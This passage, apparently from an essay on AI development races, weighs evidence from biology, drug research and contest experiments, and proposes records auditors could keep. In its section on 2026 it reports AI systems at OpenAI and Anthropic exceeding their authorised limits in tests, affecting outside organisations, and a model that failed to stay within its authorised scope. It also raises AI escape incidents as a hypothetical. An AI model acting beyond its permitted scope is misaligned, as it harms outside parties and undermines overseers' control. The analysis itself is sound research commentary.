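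On average, structural-genomics groups finished their structures more than a year sooner than ordinary laboratories, mainly because they rarely stopped to write a paper. Someone who saw only the averages might wrongly conclude that these groups, which faced less competition, were in a greater hurry.

The economists also surveyed researchers from several fields and randomly varied how competitive a project seemed. The answers suggested that researchers would work faster and do fewer quality checks on projects that seemed very competitive. This is useful evidence about the mechanism because the experiment changed only what researchers believed about their rivals, although they may act differently on their own projects than they say they would in a survey.

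### What the biologists had no reason to fear

This gives far better evidence that competition makes people less careful than four hand-picked races do. It supports the step in the basic race model where fear of being overtaken leads a competitor to drop precautions. That fear can have an effect even when coming second is not a disaster. Hill and Stein (2023), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that teams beaten to a discovery were only 2.6% less likely to publish.

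But the contest models also give competitors a reason to be careful, because a careless winner suffers from the catastrophe along with everyone else. A biologist who rushes risks little by comparison. Suppose carelessness gives a competitor a 50% chance of a bad result, and a win without one is worth 1. If the bad result is a flawed structure that still brings 80% of the credit, a careless win is worth 0.9 on average. If it is a catastrophe that leaves the winner with nothing, a careless win is worth only 0.5.

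Flawed structures can also be replaced, whereas a shared catastrophe might leave nobody to make repairs. Hill and Stein found that later teams eventually recovered most of the lost quality, usually by repeating the whole experiment at a typical cost of $120,000. They estimate that these repairs have cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion in total since 1971, with a wider range if the cost of each repair is uncertain.

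The protein data cannot settle the main dispute between the models. In Tan's model, the danger does not affect the decision to race, while in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* it can restrain both sides. The biologists faced no such danger, so their rushing is compatible with both models. They also knew little about each other's progress, so their behaviour doesn't show how a competitor would react to learning that a rival was close or far behind.

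Structural biologists may have overestimated their rivals, as American officials did in the 1950s. According to an article by iSchools, an association of information schools, a survey of 877 structural biologists found that they greatly overestimated how likely they were to be beaten and how much it would hurt them. They put the chance at 27%, but only about 8% of the structures from ordinary laboratories in *Race to the Bottom* were in a visible race. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the archive can miss a team that gave up early. Still, these scientists seem to have misjudged the competition despite their field's public records and frequent publication, so it would not be surprising if AI companies did too.

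### Drug companies that raced less than expected

Cockburn and Henderson (1994), in *Racing To Invest?*, found little sign of racing in drug research, even though it looks like a textbook patent race, in which several companies look for similar compounds and the first to patent one gains a large advantage. They used internal data from 10 major drug companies, broken down by research programme.

If a discovery in biology opened up a promising way to treat heart disease, ten companies might all increase their spending in the same year without paying any attention to one another. An outsider who saw only their budgets could easily conclude that they were racing. Internal records can show whether a company increased its spending when the discovery appeared or only when it heard about a rival's programme.

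The finding is compatible with the one about proteins. Cockburn and Henderson asked whether rivalry drove how much companies invested, while Hill and Stein asked whether it affected how carefully people worked. A company could keep its budget the same and still skip a check to save a month. Drug companies also have less freedom to skip checks in the later stages, since regulators require trials before a drug goes on sale.

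Cockburn and Henderson's result is still a reason not to assume that companies must be racing because the market rewards whoever is first. Tan, for example, assumes that the United States and China are already racing for advanced AI. Cockburn and Henderson could check a similar assumption because 10 companies let outsiders study their programmes in detail. AI companies could give outsiders the same access.

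### Contests for money

In a laboratory experiment, researchers control the prize, the rules and what each player knows. In a simple version, two people each spend part of an allowance to compete for a prize worth V, and each person's chance of winning is their own spending divided by the total. In equilibrium each spends V/4. If the prize is 100, each spends 25 and expects to gain 50 − 25 = 25. A player who raised her spending to 30 while the other stayed at 25 would win about 54.5% of the time and gain only 24.5 on average.

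*A Survey of Experimental Research on Contests, All-Pay Auctions and Tournaments* (Dechenaux, Kovenock and Sheremeta, 2015) reports that real players often spend more than this. One possible reason is that people enjoy winning. If winning is worth 60 to each player on top of the prize of 100, equilibrium spending rises to (100 + 60)/4 = 40 each. The players would also spend 15 each on a contest with no prize.

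Overspending counts against a model's numerical predictions but not necessarily against its predictions about the direction of change, since these players still spend more when the prize grows. It also affects how researchers should measure enmity, because people who enjoy beating a rival behave as if losing were worse than the money alone implies. A modeller who counted only profits could set enmity too low and badly underestimate the risk in the basic race.

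In ordinary contest experiments, only the players' own money is at stake. To test the brake, an experiment would need a loss that one player's action can impose on everyone. It would be fairly easy to turn Tan's payoffs into such an experiment. Each participant would receive 150 tokens and could pay 10 to "deploy". The first to deploy would have an 80% chance of winning 30 tokens and a 20% chance of causing both players to lose D tokens. In the first version, a computer would deploy whenever the participant waited.

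| Shared loss D | Expected result of deploying first | Expected result if the computer deploys | Advantage of deploying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | +10 | −4 | 14 |
| 100 | −6 | −20 | 14 |

The advantage is 14 in both rows, so Tan's model predicts that participants will deploy equally often. If fewer participants deployed when D was 100, they would be responding to a danger they could not avoid by waiting.

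In the second version, another participant would replace the computer, and neither player would gain or lose anything if both waited. When D is 20, waiting together would be unstable, because either player could gain 10 by deploying. When D is 100, deploying would turn a safe 0 into an expected loss of 6, so two players who trusted each other would both wait. But if each expected the other to deploy, both would still deploy. Unlike historians studying Stalin and Truman, researchers could ask the players before each choice what they expected.

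Such an experiment would show whether people follow the reasoning in the models, but not whether a government would. Volunteers risk losing 100 tokens, while a government risks losing its country and may also be under pressure from its own air force for a larger budget.

### A prediction made before the events

In the abstract of *The Suicide Region*, a draft from December 2025, Tan (2025) predicts that "warning shots", limited disasters that show much worse ones are possible, "will fail to deter AGI acceleration". AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can do any intellectual task a person can. Many people expect instead that a warning shot would make AI developers slow down. Because the draft predates the incidents of summer 2026, Tan cannot have fitted his prediction to them.

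He reasons that a warning shot raises people's estimate of the damage, D, but D cancels out of the decision to deploy. He allows that a warning shot could still slow the race if it led governments to make developers liable for unsafe systems or to share the winner's profits. He also allows that it could speed up the race if each competitor thought its own system was safer than its rival's.

Another exception, which Tan does not discuss in this context, is an incident in which an AI system escapes its limits. Such an incident provides evidence about how likely a failure is, as well as how bad one would be. In his model, a higher probability of failure makes racing less attractive, unlike greater damage. A small increase in that probability would not stop a race for a very large prize, but it could stop one where the prize was barely large enough to justify racing.

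| What developers do after a warning shot | How Tan's model could explain it |
|---|---|
| Carry on | They revised only their estimate of the damage |
| Speed up | Each believes its own system is safer than its rivals' |
| Slow down | They now think failure is more likely, or new rules changed what they stand to gain or lose |

Since the model can explain all three, the developers' conduct alone can't test it. A fair test also requires records of what they came to believe.

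Tan cites conduct from before 2026, such as OpenAI's decision in May 2024 to disband a team that worked on the safety of very advanced systems. But he uses it to motivate the model, so it can't also count as a successful prediction. His diagram places the current race in the region where competitors deploy at an expected loss, but he does not measure any of the quantities that determine this placement.

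### Pledges and pauses in 2026

In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Pausing would then depend on the capability gap, as precaution does in the basic race. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by contrast, a longer lead can make the leader more inclined to race when the danger is at an intermediate level.

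Such a condition is rarely put in writing. A historian of the missile race would learn a lot from a Soviet document that said when the leadership would and would not slow down. But a company writes a published policy partly for the public, and it may have several reasons for dropping a promise. Its behavior when its lead widens will be better evidence.

That summer, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic went beyond the limits the companies had set for them in tests and affected outside organisations. OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Anthropic reported halting some outside evaluations and pausing its riskier training environments for several weeks (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026).

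In late September, after another incident, OpenAI announced a broader pause for its most capable models. The Associated Press (2026), in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models*, reported that the company would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope during internal tests.

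*Cooperating against Catastrophe* notes that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in September for slowing AI development so that safety research could catch up. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon supported him, as did Elon Musk. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter urging the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools a slowdown would require.

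On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, dated November 2026, points out that the accord sets no penalties and does not limit how fast the companies develop AI. In Gan's model the accord therefore does not slow the race, although better safety work can reduce the danger. Requiring every laboratory to spend 25% of its computing power on safety would lower the probability of a catastrophe in his main scenario from 75% to about 54%. A common rule on speed would lower it to about 4%.

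### Why the pauses are weak evidence

The August pauses seem to be only weak evidence against Tan. There were incidents, and two leading companies slowed part of their work, but these pauses were brief. In Gan's model, with the value he fits for the advantage of arriving early, a company that finishes two weeks after an otherwise equal rival still has about a 49% chance of winning. OpenAI paused only some of its training, so it may have lost less than two weeks. A precaution that reduces the chance of winning so little would be worth taking even for a company that thought the danger was small. OpenAI's later pause is stronger evidence against Tan the longer it lasted while rivals kept training.

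The companies also had other reasons to stop. A company whose systems have affected outsiders has to find the fault, reassure its customers and prepare for lawsuits. Suppose companies worried about a shared catastrophe would pause after such an incident 90% of the time, and companies worried only about lawsuits and customers would pause 80% of the time. A pause would then raise the probability that a company was worried about a shared catastrophe from 50% to only 53%.

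Shelving a finished model costs a company more than a two-week pause, but it also protects the company. A model that does not stay within its authorised scope is a poor product, and its owner would bear much of the harm from releasing it. A better test would be a delay that was expensive for the company and mainly protected other people.

It is also hard to tell whether the companies were responding to each other. When one laboratory slows down, its rivals slow part of the way in Gan's model but go ahead in Tan's. OpenAI and Anthropic both had incidents of their own that summer, so each might have paused even if the other had carried on. Hill and Stein dealt with a similar problem by looking at groups that had less reason to race. Researchers could compare OpenAI and Anthropic with AI companies that had no incident, but the comparison would be imperfect because those companies also read about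 the incidents.

Most of what outsiders know comes from the companies. They choose which pauses to announce, and when they say training has stopped, outsiders can't tell how much of it continued. A company could also pause quietly to avoid encouraging its rivals. The calls for a slower pace are even harder to interpret, because a leader who fears a catastrophe and one who wants competitors to slow down could sign the same statement. Without records of their private estimates, outsiders have no good way to tell them apart.

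### What companies and auditors could record now

Observers of a technology race today have an advantage over historians of the atomic bomb because they can ask for evidence before anyone knows the outcome. The most useful records would be fairly easy to keep.

| Record | What it should contain | What it would help to test |
|---|---|---|
| Dated risk estimates | The probability of a catastrophe and its likely size, given separately before each major decision | Whether caution depends on the probability, as in Tan's model, or also on the size |
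| Safety spending | Staff, computing power and days of testing, with a list of checks that somebody proposed and managers dropped | Whether care falls as the lead narrows |
| Beliefs about rivals | The estimated lead in months, and what each rival would do during a pause | Whether companies are more willing to pause when they expect others to match them |
| Reasons for each delay | Every reason the decision-makers gave, and its rough importance | Whether safety, lawsuits, faulty products or shortages caused the delay |

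Auditors should collect risk estimates from several people separately, because a single figure agreed by a committee would hide the sort of disagreement that divided the American government over the hydrogen bomb. They should also record who saw each estimate before the decision, so that nobody later assumes a chief executive knew what an engineer feared.

Beliefs about rivals can be checked quickly. Staff could predict when a competitor would release its next model and how well it would perform on a particular test, and auditors could compare the predictions with what happened a few months later. If staff regularly expected rivals to be six months further ahead than they were, researchers would know that staff perceived the gap as too narrow. A company's best model may be unreleased, so auditors should also record when each system first reached a given level inside the company.

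A log of safety delays would be badly biased if it left out the delays that managers refused. Imagine two companies that each accept five delays in a year, one from six proposals and the other from 50. They would look equally careful in a list of accepted delays, although the first refused one proposal and the second refused 45.

Records like these would allow a simple test of direction that doesn't require an exact value for any quantity in the models. Researchers could look at 20 occasions when a company believed its lead had shrunk since its previous release, and count how often it tested the new model less thoroughly. If the lead made no difference and each outcome was a coin toss, there would be about a 2% chance of finding less testing on 15 or more occasions. The occasions would have to be reasonably independent, which is doubtful if most of them come from one company. Researchers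 would also need to check that the tests had not just become faster, since a company that automates its testing can do the same work in fewer days.

Companies have reasons not to keep such records. A written estimate that a product has a 5% chance of causing a disaster would be very useful to somebody suing the company, so lawyers may advise staff not to write it down. People who expect outsiders to read their estimates may also write what they want outsiders to believe. Sealing the records would reduce both problems. An independent auditor could receive a copy on the day of each decision and keep it sealed for an agreed number of years, except in emergencies. The auditor would need to hold every record from the start, because a company that chose later which ones to hand over could leave out the worst.
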